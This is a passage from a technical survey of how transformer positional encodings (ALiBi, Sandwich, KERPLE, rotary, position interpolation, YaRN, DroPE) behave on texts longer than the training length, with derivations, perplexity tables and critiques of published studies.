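If the whole sum is finite, the part from j onwards shrinks to zero as j grows. We can therefore choose j so that tokens j or more positions back get as small a share of the attention as we like, however long the text is. Removing those tokens changes the head's output by at most twice their share times the largest value-vector norm, so the head behaves almost exactly like one with a hard window of j tokens.

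This is correct, but it does not fully establish the claim. The condition does not include the training length, and a window helps only if the model has learned to use everything inside it. For example, Chi and colleagues' windows of 120 tokens or more failed. ALiBi is another counterexample. Its factors, e^(−mt), form a geometric series with a finite sum for any positive slope m, so ALiBi always meets the condition. Yet Chi and colleagues' ALiBi model collapsed when they flattened the slopes by a factor of 64.

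Qin and colleagues also use the sum to estimate the receptive field, as the smallest number of recent tokens whose factors make up all but a fraction ε of the total. They call this the theoretical receptive field, but tokens outside it can still affect the prediction, unlike tokens beyond the limit set by a stack of hard windows. For ALiBi it is ln(1/ε)/m, which at ε = 1% is the soft window of 4.6/m tokens from the previous section. For a bias of −2 ln n, where n is the distance plus one, the factors are 1/n². Qin and colleagues approximate the sum with an integral and get 1/ε, or 100 tokens at 1%, while the exact sum gives 61.

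Lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% lengthens ALiBi's receptive field by half and makes the 1/n² field ten times as long. Raising a token's content score by a given amount adds a fixed number of tokens to an ALiBi head's reach, but it multiplies the reach of a 1/n² or Sandwich head. If a token's score is 5 higher than the rest, a 1/n² head reaches 12 times as far for it, and Sandwich's flattest head reaches more than 400 times as far.

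The table gives this field at 1% for several biases, and the share of a head's weight that falls more than 512 tokens back in an 8,192-token text. Both columns are calculated as if all tokens were equally relevant.

| Factor b | Tokens holding 99% | Weight beyond 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−ln² n) | 9 | 0% |
| 1/n² | 61 | 0.1% |
| ALiBi, flattest head | 1,179 | 14% |
| 1/n^1.1 (Sandwich, h = 6) | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 20% |
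| 1/n | no limit | 29% |
| 1/n^0.825 (Sandwich, h = 8) | no limit | 47% |

A sum can be finite and still put the 99% point absurdly far away, as 1/n^1.1 does.

The KERPLE paper estimates the receptive field from the formula in another way, as the distance at which the bias reaches −2, which cuts a token's weight to 14%. By that measure, ALiBi's flattest head has a field of 512 tokens and Sandwich's only about five, the opposite order from the table. Sandwich's head penalises each distant token heavily, but there are so many distant tokens that together they keep about half the weight.

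Qin and colleagues compare their estimate with the ERF of trained models and find that the curves for five biases follow the same overall trend. Because their ERF describes attention in one layer, the match shows only that the content of the text doesn't overturn the pattern set by the bias, not how far influence travels through a whole model. For 1/n², 99% of the influence comes from the last 61 tokens in one layer, but from roughly the last 770 if we pass it through 12 layers without shortcut connections.

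### Biases that fail the condition

Qin and colleagues proved only that a finite sum is enough. To test whether it is also necessary, they trained models with the factor 1/n or 1/(n ln n), whose sums grow slowly without limit. At 512 tokens, both models were within 2% of the 1/n² model on all four datasets, but at 9,216 tokens the differences were large.

| Perplexity at 9,216 tokens | 1/n² | 1/(n ln n) | 1/n |
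|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 21.90 | 27.63 | 58.46 |
| Books | 6.99 | 10.65 | 26.34 |
| Code | 2.02 | 16.35 | 76.78 |
| Wikipedia and books | 16.28 | 133.36 | 204.10 |

An experiment in the KERPLE paper also supports this. Chi and colleagues tried bell-shaped biases, which fall to zero at long distances instead of becoming more and more negative, so every distant token adds about 1 to the sum. Perplexity on ArXiv rose from 6.73 at 512 tokens to 220 at the longest length they tested.

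But experiments only test finite lengths, and the sum of 1/(n ln n) grows very slowly, by only 0.37 between 512 and 8,192 tokens. A simpler explanation is that these models fail because they give too much weight to distances they never saw in training. In a text of 8,192 tokens, that weight is 29% for 1/n and about 12–16% for 1/(n ln n), against 0.1% for 1/n². The two explanations make different predictions for 1/n^1.1, because its sum is finite but it puts 20% of its weight beyond 512 tokens, more than the 1/(n ln n) model that failed. Training a model with that factor in every head would help to decide between them, but Qin and colleagues did not try it.

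### Does every head have to pass?

For Sandwich, multiplying the fitted slope of 0.825 by 8 gives 6.6, so a head's factors fall roughly as 1/n^(6.6/h). Their sum is finite only if the exponent is above 1. The three flattest heads, with h = 6.67, 7.33 and 8, have exponents of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.83, so their sums are infinite. The spacing of the cosines' scales gives 6.95 instead of 6.6, which leaves two heads with infinite sums. With either value, the model has heads that don't meet the condition, yet it predicts ArXiv as well at 8,192 tokens as at 512.

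Strictly speaking, the infinite sum diverges for every Sandwich head. A sum of 64 cosines can't go below −64, so the bias never falls below −128/h and the factors never shrink to zero. This makes no practical difference for the steepest head, whose factors are around e^(−96) at long distances. We can therefore learn little from the infinite sum about texts of a few thousand tokens.

The appendix to Exploring Transformer Extrapolation nevertheless lists Sandwich among the biases that satisfy the condition. The argument there has three faults:

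- It takes cos x − 1 to be below −1 for every x above π/2. The cosine becomes positive again, and at x = 2π the expression is 0.
- It lets the number of cosines that the distance has passed grow without limit, although there are only 64.
- It applies Raabe's test, a standard check for whether a series has a finite sum, the wrong way round. The test takes the limit of t · (g(t)/g(t+1) − 1) for terms g(t). A limit above 1 means that the sum is finite, and a limit below 1 means that it is infinite. For 1/t², whose sum is finite, the limit is 2.

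For Sandwich, the limit is 6.95/h. The appendix concludes that the sum is finite when this limit is below 1, a condition that holds for only the two flattest heads and fails for the ten steeper ones. Qin and colleagues say that their bound is loose and that the conditions used in practice are broader. The mistake does not affect the main theorem or the results for ALiBi and 1/n².

They also looked at a trained KERPLE model and found that its learned exponents were above 1. A head can have such an exponent and still be nearly flat, so this is compatible with the KERPLE paper, in which Chi and colleagues report that training produced several nearly flat heads. With invented values of r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0.001, a token 512 places back keeps 44% of the current token's factor, yet the sum of the factors is finite and reaches 99% of its total about 99,000 tokens back. Whether the exponent is above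 1 also depends on where the software applies the bias. If it divides the bias by √d, as in the KERPLE paper's formula, the true exponent is r₁/8.

A model seems to tolerate a minority of far-reaching heads. Chi and colleagues' altered ALiBi models also suggest this, since two or five heads with long soft windows did little harm, while eleven did severe harm. However, Sandwich's perplexity is rising on every dataset by the time inputs reach 8,192 tokens, so its flat heads may only be delaying the decline in performance.

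### Why ALiBi improves in one paper and worsens in another

In the tables of Qin and colleagues, ALiBi's perplexity on WikiText-103 falls from 24.22 at 512 tokens to 22.12 at 9,216. In those of Chi and colleagues, it rises with length on every dataset. The results probably differ because Chi and colleagues score the same final tokens at every length, whereas Qin and colleagues appear to cut the text into separate pieces, which gives longer inputs an advantage because of the early token curse. Qin and colleagues don't state which method produced their tables, but they found sliding windows to be 44 times slower than separate pieces.

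The KERPLE paper comes close to a controlled comparison with Chi and colleagues' later study, because it uses the same model size, training length and datasets but scores separate pieces of text. In the KERPLE paper, ALiBi's perplexity on ArXiv falls from 6.12 at 512 tokens to 5.78 at 16,384 instead of rising.

We can check the explanation against Qin and colleagues' numbers. Suppose that starting a new piece adds a fixed amount of loss and that text more than 512 tokens back has no effect on the loss. The average loss is then a + c/L for pieces of L tokens, with constants a and c, and each doubling of L should reduce the loss by half as much as the one before. For ALiBi on WikiText-103, the average negative log-probability falls by 0.049, 0.024, 0.012 and 0.005 over the four doublings from 512 to 8,192, so the improvement almost exactly halves each time.

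The same formula can show which biases do more than this. The table lists the perplexity it predicts at 8,192 tokens when a and c are fitted to the perplexities at 512 and 1,024.

| Bias | 512 | 1,024 | 8,192, predicted | 8,192, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 24.22 | 23.06 | 22.09 | 22.14 |
| 1/n² | 24.25 | 23.03 | 22.01 | 21.95 |
| KERPLE, logarithmic | 24.12 | 22.93 | 21.94 | 21.82 |
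| Sandwich | 24.76 | 23.63 | 22.68 | 23.20 |

Nearly all of ALiBi's apparent gain comes from how it is tested. KERPLE does about 0.5% better than the prediction, so it benefits slightly from distant text. Sandwich does 2% worse, which agrees with the rise Chi and colleagues saw beyond 2,048 tokens.

The protocols don't explain the whole difference. On the other three datasets, ALiBi ends about 1–2% above the same kind of prediction, a smaller loss than the 3–6% that Chi and colleagues measured. The rest could come from the different software, the mostly different text, or the fact that Chi and colleagues scored only 1,000 tokens per test.

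## Sinusoidal and rotary encodings past the training length

Sinusoidal and rotary encodings represent positions by waves that rise and fall, so a token 2,000 places back can score as high as the previous one. Unlike a distance bias, they have no rule that favours recent tokens and continues smoothly beyond the training length. Small models with either encoding fail soon after the input exceeds the training length. Most current language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, still use rotary encoding, often with corrections developed from 2023 on.

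### The jump at the last trained position

The sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer gives position m a vector with these entries:

p(m, 2i) = sin( m / 10000^(2i/d) )

p(m, 2i + 1) = cos( m / 10000^(2i/d) )

Here d is the embedding size and i runs from 1 to d/2. Beyond the training length, the slowest waves take values that never occurred in training. The slowest sine rises from 0 to 0.05 over the first 512 positions, then reaches 0.20 at position 2,048 and 0.73 at position 8,192.

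Chi and colleagues trained models with sinusoidal and rotary encodings on 512-token sequences, in the same setup as their ALiBi and Sandwich models. The table gives their perplexity.

| Evaluation length | Sinusoidal, ArXiv | Sinusoidal, web | Rotary, ArXiv | Rotary, web | Rotary, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.8 | 26 | 5.25 | 23.0 | 2.82 |
| 1,024 | 1,070 | 14,168 | 16.02 | 61 | 3.86 |
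| 2,048 | 1,784 | 20,370 | 33.76 | 96 | 5.94 |
| 4,096 | 18,050 | 42,003 | 71.96 | 232 | 11.1 |
| 8,192 | 44,100 | 67,869 | 111 | 343 | 20.2 |

On ArXiv, the sinusoidal model's perplexity rises from 5.8 at its training length to 1,070 at twice that length. On long web texts, the model does worse than if it gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, which would produce a perplexity of 50,000.

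When the sinusoidal model predicted token 2,048, the cumulative normalized gradient jumped at token 512, the last position that occurred in training. Chi and colleagues repeated the measurement with a model trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and the jump moved to token 128, again the last training position. The influential token was 1,536 places before the predicted one in the first case and 1,920 in the second, so its distance can't explain why it mattered.

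Chi and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. They think the model learned to use the particular position vectors it received in training instead of the distances between them, as Ofir Press, the first author of the ALiBi paper, had suggested. They don't explain why only the last trained position gets the extra influence. The highest position in a training text always belonged to the most recent token, which usually matters most for the next word, so a head may have learned to attend to high positions. It might then settle on token 512 because all later tokens have unfamiliar vectors.

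If the jump accounts for more than 1% of the gradient, the empirical receptive field (ERF) is over 1,500 tokens, and the coverage rule correctly predicts failure. But the ERF would not show that so much of the influence comes from a single old token. As with the other failing models, the gradients come from texts that the model already predicts badly, so they are better for diagnosing the failure than for predicting it.

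### Adding a constant to every position

A simpler way to find out whether a model relies on positions or distances is to add the same number k to every position. Token i then gets the position vector for i + k:

input(i) = word vector(wᵢ) + position vector(i + k)

Shifting every position by the same amount keeps the distances between tokens the same, so a model that relies only on distances should give the same predictions. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested this on 11 models with learned absolute positions, from 123 million to 30 billion parameters. They kept every shifted position within the range the models were trained on, so unlike in a test of length extrapolation, unseen positions can't explain worse results.

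Their first experiment used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a point if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. Scores dropped sharply with the shift for every model family except RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word. In GPT-2, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

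Sinha and colleagues got much worse results when they also shifted the special token that marks the start of the input, so they left that token in place and added an end-of-sentence token before each sentence. The remaining losses are therefore unlikely to come from a missing start marker.

Sinha and colleagues then tested five sizes of OPT, a family of next-word models, on six tasks such as common-sense questions and paraphrase detection. With five worked examples in the prompt, shifting reduced accuracy by 2–40%, and without examples the losses were larger. Bigger models were more affected. The effect was also erratic, and OPT's 30-billion-parameter model did its best on the paraphrase task, without examples, when every position was 300 higher than usual. Fine-tuning didn't remove the dependence. Models they fine-tuned at one shift did worse at the others, and fine-tuning and testing at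 the same non-zero shift gave worse results than using no shift.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-word models degrade more because the causal mask already gives them some information about position, and the shifted table conflicts with it. In their best-known example, GPT-2 continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" after a shift of about ten positions. This example is less well controlled than the main experiments because the shifted prompt also had two extra special tokens at the start, so the shift may not be the only cause.

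Relative encodings always pass this test, because (m + k) − (n + k) = m − n. Sinha and colleagues point out that it can't be used to study them. Absolute encodings can learn to pass it approximately. *SHAPE* (2021) adds a random constant to all positions during training of a translation model. When the researchers moved the first of ten sentences in a text to the end, that model's translation of the sentence got worse by much less than an ordinary model's did. (Sandwich goes further and keeps only the part of the sinusoidal encoding that depends on distance.)

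Passing the test doesn't make a model extrapolate, however. Rotary encoding passes it exactly, and the rotary model's perplexity still triples at 1,024 tokens.

### Rotary encoding as rotation

In every layer, rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin. The angle is the token's position multiplied by a frequency θ, which differs from pair to pair:

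θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d), for j from 0 to d/2 − 1

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, and 10,000 is the base. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, only the difference between their angles affects the dot product. The score, before division by √d, is

Σⱼ [ (q₂ⱼk₂ⱼ + q₂ⱼ₊₁k₂ⱼ₊₁) · cos((m − n)θⱼ) + (q₂ⱼk₂ⱼ₊₁ − q₂ⱼ₊₁k₂ⱼ) · sin((m − n)θⱼ) ]

which depends on the tokens' contents and on the distance m − n.

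In the four-token example from the first section, "its" has the query (2, 0, 1, 1) and "dog" has the key (1, 0, 1, 1). The four entries form two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 0.01, so the score at distance r is 2cos(r) + 2cos(0.01r). The score is 4 at distance 0, 1.2 at the actual distance of 2, and 3.9 at distance 6, so it goes up and down with distance instead of falling steadily. The formula does not by itself make a head favor nearby tokens, so any such preference has to come from training.

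### Which angles are new beyond 512 tokens

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) defines the wavelength of a pair of dimensions as the number of tokens the pair takes to complete a full turn, 2π/θ. During training, a pair whose wavelength is shorter than the training length completes at least one full turn, while a pair with a longer wavelength covers only part of the circle.

Chi and colleagues' models have 64 entries per head, which form 32 pairs. The table shows how far some of these pairs rotate over the longest distance in texts of three lengths.

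| Pair j | Wavelength (tokens) | Text of 512 | Text of 1,024 | Text of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 81 turns | 163 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 15 | 471 | 1.1 turns | 2.2 turns | 17 turns |
| 16 | 628 | 293° | 1.6 turns | 13 turns |
| 20 | 1,987 | 93° | 185° | 4.1 turns |
| 24 | 6,283 | 29° | 59° | 1.3 turns |
| 31 | 47,117 | 4° | 8° | 63° |

The 16 fastest pairs complete a turn within the training length of 512 tokens and the 16 slowest do not, so only the slow pairs reach new angles on longer texts. When pair 31 goes from 4° to 8°, its cosine falls from 0.998 to 0.990, which hardly affects the score. By contrast, the cosine for pair 20 never falls below about −0.05 in training, but it reaches −1 in a text of 1,024 tokens. Medium-slow pairs such as pair 20 are therefore the most likely source of trouble just past the training length.

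Later evidence fits this. *LeRoPE* (2026) discusses work in which removing the rotation from the slowest pairs at test time did little harm. A smaller base speeds up every pair except the first. With a base of 90 instead of 10,000, every pair in a 64-entry head would complete a turn within 512 tokens. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) reports that lowering the base can improve extrapolation because more pairs complete a turn within the training length. It also gives a formula that uses the base and the training length to predict how far a model can extrapolate, but cautions against treating the result as a hard limit for all models.

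New combinations of angles could also cause problems beyond the training length, even among the fast pairs, which have each been through every angle separately. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted the rotary score formula to random points at distances of up to 2,048 tokens. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it, because terms that cancelled each other at short distances no longer did. A token with such a score would take all the attention. The scores were invented, so this simulation shows what the formula allows, not what trained heads do. When they penalised large coefficients, the extrapolated scores were about as small as those within the range.

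Slow pairs can also reveal absolute positions. If a pair never completes a turn in training, every token has a unique angle relative to the first token. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model can use this angle to work out each token's position. The constant-shift test can't detect this, because it shifts the first token by the same amount as the others.

### What the gradients and perplexity of rotary models show

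On texts of 2,048 tokens, the rotary model's gradient is spread widely rather than concentrated on the most recent 512 tokens. Chi and colleagues attribute the model's failure to a training length that doesn't cover its receptive field. But Sandwich's gradients also extend well beyond 512 tokens and its perplexity improves, so a long receptive field alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

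Chen, Wong and colleagues found more informative evidence about the cause in LLaMA, a family of rotary models trained on 2,048 tokens. The models failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900, only 100 tokens earlier. The rotary score between two tokens 100 places apart is the same wherever they are in the text, so the answer's position can't be the problem. The failure must come from the other tokens, most likely those more than 2,048 places away. This supports Chi and colleagues' general idea that distant tokens cause the failure, and it explains why restricting rotary layers to a window helps the hybrid models described earlier.

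These results come from models without any correction for length. Chi and colleagues tested a small rotary model from 2023, so their result is weak evidence of how badly a current model would fail. The much larger LLaMA-7B failed more severely, with its perplexity on books rising from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. In Tang and colleagues' test, however, Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity stayed nearly constant up to twice its training window.

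### Position interpolation

Chen, Wong and colleagues keep distances within the trained range by scaling positions down. To extend a model from a training length L to a new length L′, their method replaces position m with m · L/L′ before the rotation. When L is 2,048 and L′ is 8,192, a token 3,000 places back gets the angles that belonged to a distance of 750, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The rotation formula accepts fractional positions, so it needs no other change.

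They also derive an upper limit on how far the score at a fractional position can differ from a straight line between the scores at the two neighbouring whole positions. This limit is about 600 times smaller than the known upper limit on scores at arbitrary distances, but the two limits apply to different quantities, so the ratio doesn't mean that interpolation is 600 times more accurate.

The experiments are more convincing. On 8,192-token inputs, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of over 1,000 when used directly and 16.1 with interpolation. After 1,000 steps of further training on long texts, its perplexity was 6.95, lower than the original 7.20 at 2,048. The perplexity of a version extended to 32,768 tokens fell from 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context to 6.77 with 32,768. The test moved the window forward 256 tokens at a time, which largely removes the early token curse, so the improvement must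 come from text more than 2,048 tokens back. We can therefore infer from perplexity alone that the receptive field grew, but not by how much. On mathematics papers, the same model's perplexity fell to 2.24 at 16,384 tokens, then rose to 2.48 at 32,768.

Chen, Wong and colleagues also measured the effective context window, which they define as the largest distance from which a model can retrieve a passkey. They tested 32 distances with ten random five-digit passkeys each, and counted a distance as reachable if the model succeeded at least 20% of the time there and at every shorter distance. With interpolation, models reached their full target length after 200 training steps. Without it, more than 10,000 steps of training on long texts raised the distance only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

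The passkey measure captures a different kind of receptive field from the ERF that Chi and colleagues measured. It gives the furthest distance from which a model can recover one conspicuous fact, whereas the ERF describes where most of the influence on predictions in ordinary text comes from. A model could have a reach of 32,768 tokens by the first measure and a few hundred by the second. The passkey measure is also noisy. One model's reach fell from 32,768 to 18,432 tokens partway through training and then recovered.

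### Rescaling frequencies unevenly

Interpolation makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. A distance of one token rotates the fastest pair by 57° in the original encoding, but by 14° if the positions shrink fourfold. The original LLaMA-7B scored 76.1% on BoolQ, a test with short reading passages, while the versions extended to 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens scored 73.2%, 69.8% and 64.7%. The smaller angles may explain this drop. Chen, Wong and colleagues suggest that the test depends on close attention to word order.

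Later methods therefore slow different pairs by different amounts. "NTK-aware" scaling, which an anonymous developer published on Reddit, raises the base so that the slowest pair slows by the full factor and the fastest doesn't change. The "by parts" method in *YaRN* fully slows the pairs that don't complete a turn within the training length, leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, and partly slows the rest. For the Llama family, Peng and colleagues leave pairs unchanged if they complete more than 32 turns within that length.

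The table gives each pair's wavelength in tokens under the three methods, for a 64-entry head trained on 512 tokens and extended to 2,048.

| Pair j | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 63 | 251 | 90 | 149 |
| 16 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,285 | 2,513 |
| 24 | 6,283 | 25,133 | 18,400 | 25,133 |
| 31 | 47,117 | 188,468 | 188,468 | 188,468 |

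A pair can order distances without ambiguity only up to half its wavelength, because beyond that its cosine starts to repeat values. Interpolation quadruples this range for every pair but makes every pair four times less sensitive to small differences. The other two methods keep the fast pairs sensitive enough for a head to distinguish the previous token from the one before it, but they differ in the slow pairs. With NTK-aware scaling, pair 16 goes through 1.6 turns in a text of 2,048 tokens, although it covered only 293° of the circle in training, so some angles are still new. The by-parts method produces no new angles, because it slows every pair that could reach one.

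YaRN's second correction sharpens attention by multiplying all scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold extension. Peng and colleagues found the constant by minimizing perplexity on several LLaMA models. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky repaired T5 in a similar way, so diluted attention is probably part of the problem in rotary models too.

Some methods weaken the slow pairs instead of slowing them further. *CoPE* (2026) fades them out, starting from the pairs that don't complete a turn in training, because cutting them off abruptly distorts the remaining signal.

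### When stretched distances are the right ones

Rescaling treats a token 3,000 places back as if it were, say, 750 places back. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, ask when this is reasonable. They call half a wavelength, π/θ, the field of a frequency θ. If the useful information in a text lies up to W tokens back, they argue, the best frequency is π/W, the fastest one whose field still covers W tokens. They prove this by showing that at any distance within the field, a faster frequency changes the cosine more.

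One experiment tested whether training finds such frequencies. A two-layer network was trained on generated sequences of 4,096 numbers to predict the number 16 places back. Each sequence was divided into blocks, and each number was its block's hidden value plus random noise. Across block lengths B from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in the second layer (weighted by its contribution to the scores) closely followed 3.02/B, where the theory predicts 3.14/B. Twelve-layer models trained on generated mathematics problems also used lower frequencies when the problems had more steps. Real text has dependencies at many distances, so the theory doesn't predict a single frequency for it.

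Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie then show that interpolation helps exactly when the useful distances in a longer text are stretched versions of those in training. In one experiment, a small network received eight labelled items and then a query that matched the fifth, and had to give that item's label. At this length, "the item just past the middle" and "the item eight tokens back" are the same. With 16 items they differ:

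- Without interpolation, the network attended to the same distance as before, which is now the 13th item.
- With positions halved, it attended near the middle of the list, where the ninth item stands.

Neither answer is wrong in itself. Which one is correct depends on the task.

They argue that natural language is closer to the stretched case. To check, they measured how strongly tokens at different distances predict each other (their mutual information), using vocabularies of several sizes. A larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, which changes the scale, but the profiles remained similar. These measurements are of the text itself, so they don't show how a model uses it.

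Arithmetic is different, because adding more problems to a text doesn't lengthen any single problem. In one test, Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens, received strings of arithmetic problems with numbers of one to five digits. Interpolation gave the model some ability beyond 4,096 tokens but lowered its accuracy at all lengths. It also lowered overall perplexity on long inputs, but that measure is misleading here. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing uniformly among ten digits.

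The study's "field" is a property of one frequency and its "dependency width" is a property of the data, so neither is a receptive field in Chi and colleagues' sense. The evidence that models use a given distance comes from attention patterns in two-layer networks and from accuracy.

### Reversed scores and blurred neighbours

In the four-token example, "dog" scores 4 and "chased" scores 2 for the query "its" without rotation. If both words were 102 places back, "dog" would score 1.25 and "chased" 2.19. Their contents are the same, so the rotation alone changes the order. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, call this semantic reversal and measure it by the share of distances in a text at which two keys swap order. The opposite problem, which they call positional insensitivity, occurs when moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish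 the two positions.

Fast pairs make neighbouring positions distinguishable, but over long distances their contributions swing up and down almost like random noise, which can reverse the order of two keys. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a text length beyond which a given comparison between two keys can't both distinguish neighbouring positions and keep the keys in the right order. This result applies to one score comparison in one head. It doesn't limit the length a whole model can handle, because different heads can specialise in different things.

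Their diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, takes the queries and keys that a model computes during an ordinary test and calculates what the scores would be at other distances, so it needs no additional runs. They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings and ranked the settings by which problem was more severe. The two rankings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.66). Reasoning tasks mostly showed reversal, and tasks that require finding several items mostly showed insensitivity. Tasks that ask for the item next to a target were an exception, ranking in the top three for reversal in Qwen but between 34th and 38th in Llama.

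Wu, Du and Peng then weakened or froze the fast pairs in some heads for the tasks with more reversal, and strengthened them for the other tasks. This raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama without any training. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried several strengths for each setting and reported the best result on the same questions, so some of the gain may be luck. Even with that advantage, accuracy improved in only 31 of 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. A fairer test would use one set of questions to choose the strength and another to measure accuracy.

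The Profiler uses attention scores, not gradients. It can show that a head would rank two keys differently at a distance of 50,000 tokens, but not whether that head's output affects the prediction, so it doesn't measure a receptive field either.

### Rescaled models that behave as if the text had been cut

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared YaRN, without further training, with keeping only the most recent text, up to the training length. Both methods kept perplexity steady on texts of up to twice the training length, but neither retrieved facts far from the question. YaRN's steady perplexity therefore seems to come from recent text, much as ALiBi's does.

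This is the closest any of the three recent studies comes to measuring a receptive field, but it is still an inference from perplexity and retrieval scores. Showing that the rescaled model ignores the earlier text would require deleting that text and checking whether individual predictions change, or measuring gradients with respect to it.

Gelberg and colleagues attribute the loss of retrieval to the slow pairs. Earlier work found that heads that match content rely mostly on slow pairs, while heads that attend to fixed nearby positions rely on fast ones. Any rescaling that keeps the angles within their trained range has to slow the slow pairs by the full factor, which changes the scores that content-matching heads give to distant tokens. In their example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN barely changed the average attention of a position-based head but clearly shifted a content-based head's attention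 around a hidden fact. This example covers only two hand-picked heads, so it is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

They also state that a 64-entry head with a base of 10,000 has at least five pairs that don't complete a turn in 32,000 tokens. The formula gives two, but the argument needs only one, so the error doesn't affect it.

### Dropping the encoding after training

If rotation helps training but hurts performance on long texts, a model could use it only during training. Gelberg and colleagues call their version of this idea DroPE. They train a model with rotary encoding, remove the encoding from every layer, and briefly continue training on texts of the original length.

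They explain the need for the first stage with an extreme case. If a text consists of one token repeated, a model without positional encoding attends equally to every position, and its query and key matrices get no gradient. The problem is milder in ordinary texts, but all embeddings are similar early in training, so patterns such as "attend to the previous token" develop slowly. In their experiments, models without positional encoding had a higher loss than rotary models throughout training.

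The first test compared models of about half a billion parameters, each trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model had rotary encoding for the first 14 billion tokens and none for the last 2 billion. It matched the rotary model's perplexity at the training length. The table shows the percentage of retrieval tasks that each model solved in texts twice as long as those in training, over 500 trials per task.

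| Model | Several keys asked for | One key among many | All values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary, position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary, NTK-aware | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| Rotary, YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No positional encoding | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE was best on all three tasks, but it still failed most of the time. The model that never had a positional encoding showed much of the same advantage on the last two tasks.

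They then applied the method to existing models. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, recovered over 95% of its original benchmark performance after retraining on less than 5 billion tokens, under 1% of its original training. After longer retraining, it found 74.9% of facts hidden in long texts, compared with 48.3% for YaRN and none for the unmodified model. Llama-2-7B, retrained on 20 billion tokens, averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 20.0 unmodified. The DroPE models were retrained for these comparisons, but the rescaled ones were not. The retraining used only short texts, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but a comparison with equally retrained rotary models would be fairer.

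A model without positional encoding still gets some information about position from the causal mask. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that such models form their own internal position vectors. Past the training length, these vectors take unfamiliar values too, and the models' attention can collapse. The paper proposes replacing them, in one early layer, with vectors interpolated from those within the training length, the same method that Chen, Wong and colleagues used for rotary encoding.

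## When stable perplexity is not enough: tasks that depend on distant tokens

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that although the Sandwich, KERPLE and T5 encodings use text from beyond the training length, recent tokens still have most of the influence. This suits text written by people but not parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd, because flipping any bit, however far back, changes the answer.

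### Which bits a distance bias loses

Suppose one attention head processes the string 10110010 and gives every bit the same attention score, apart from a distance bias. Each token's value is its bit, so the head's output is the share of attention weight on 1s. The table gives the weights without a bias and with an ALiBi bias of slope 1/2, the steepest in an eight-head model.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
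|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight, no bias | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Weight, slope 1/2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 14.7% | 24.3% | 40.1% |

Without a bias, the output is 0.5, and flipping any bit moves it by 0.125. With the bias, the output is 0.342. Flipping either the first or the last bit changes the correct answer, but flipping the first lowers the output only to 0.330, while flipping the last raises it to 0.743.

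The first bit's weight shrinks as the string gets longer. The last column uses the curve that Chi and colleagues fitted to Sandwich's flattest head.

| Bits in the string | No bias | ALiBi, slope 1/2 | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 0.002 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 4,096 | 0.0002 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00005 |

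If the computer stores the output as a 32-bit number near 0.5, changes smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ disappear. The head with a slope of 1/2 then loses every bit more than about 33 places back, and ALiBi's flattest head loses every bit more than about 3,000 places back. The logarithmic head keeps all 4,096 bits, but the first bit has only about a thousandth of the last bit's weight. A real network would probably lose distant bits sooner, because it has to distinguish their tiny effects from the large effects of recent bits.

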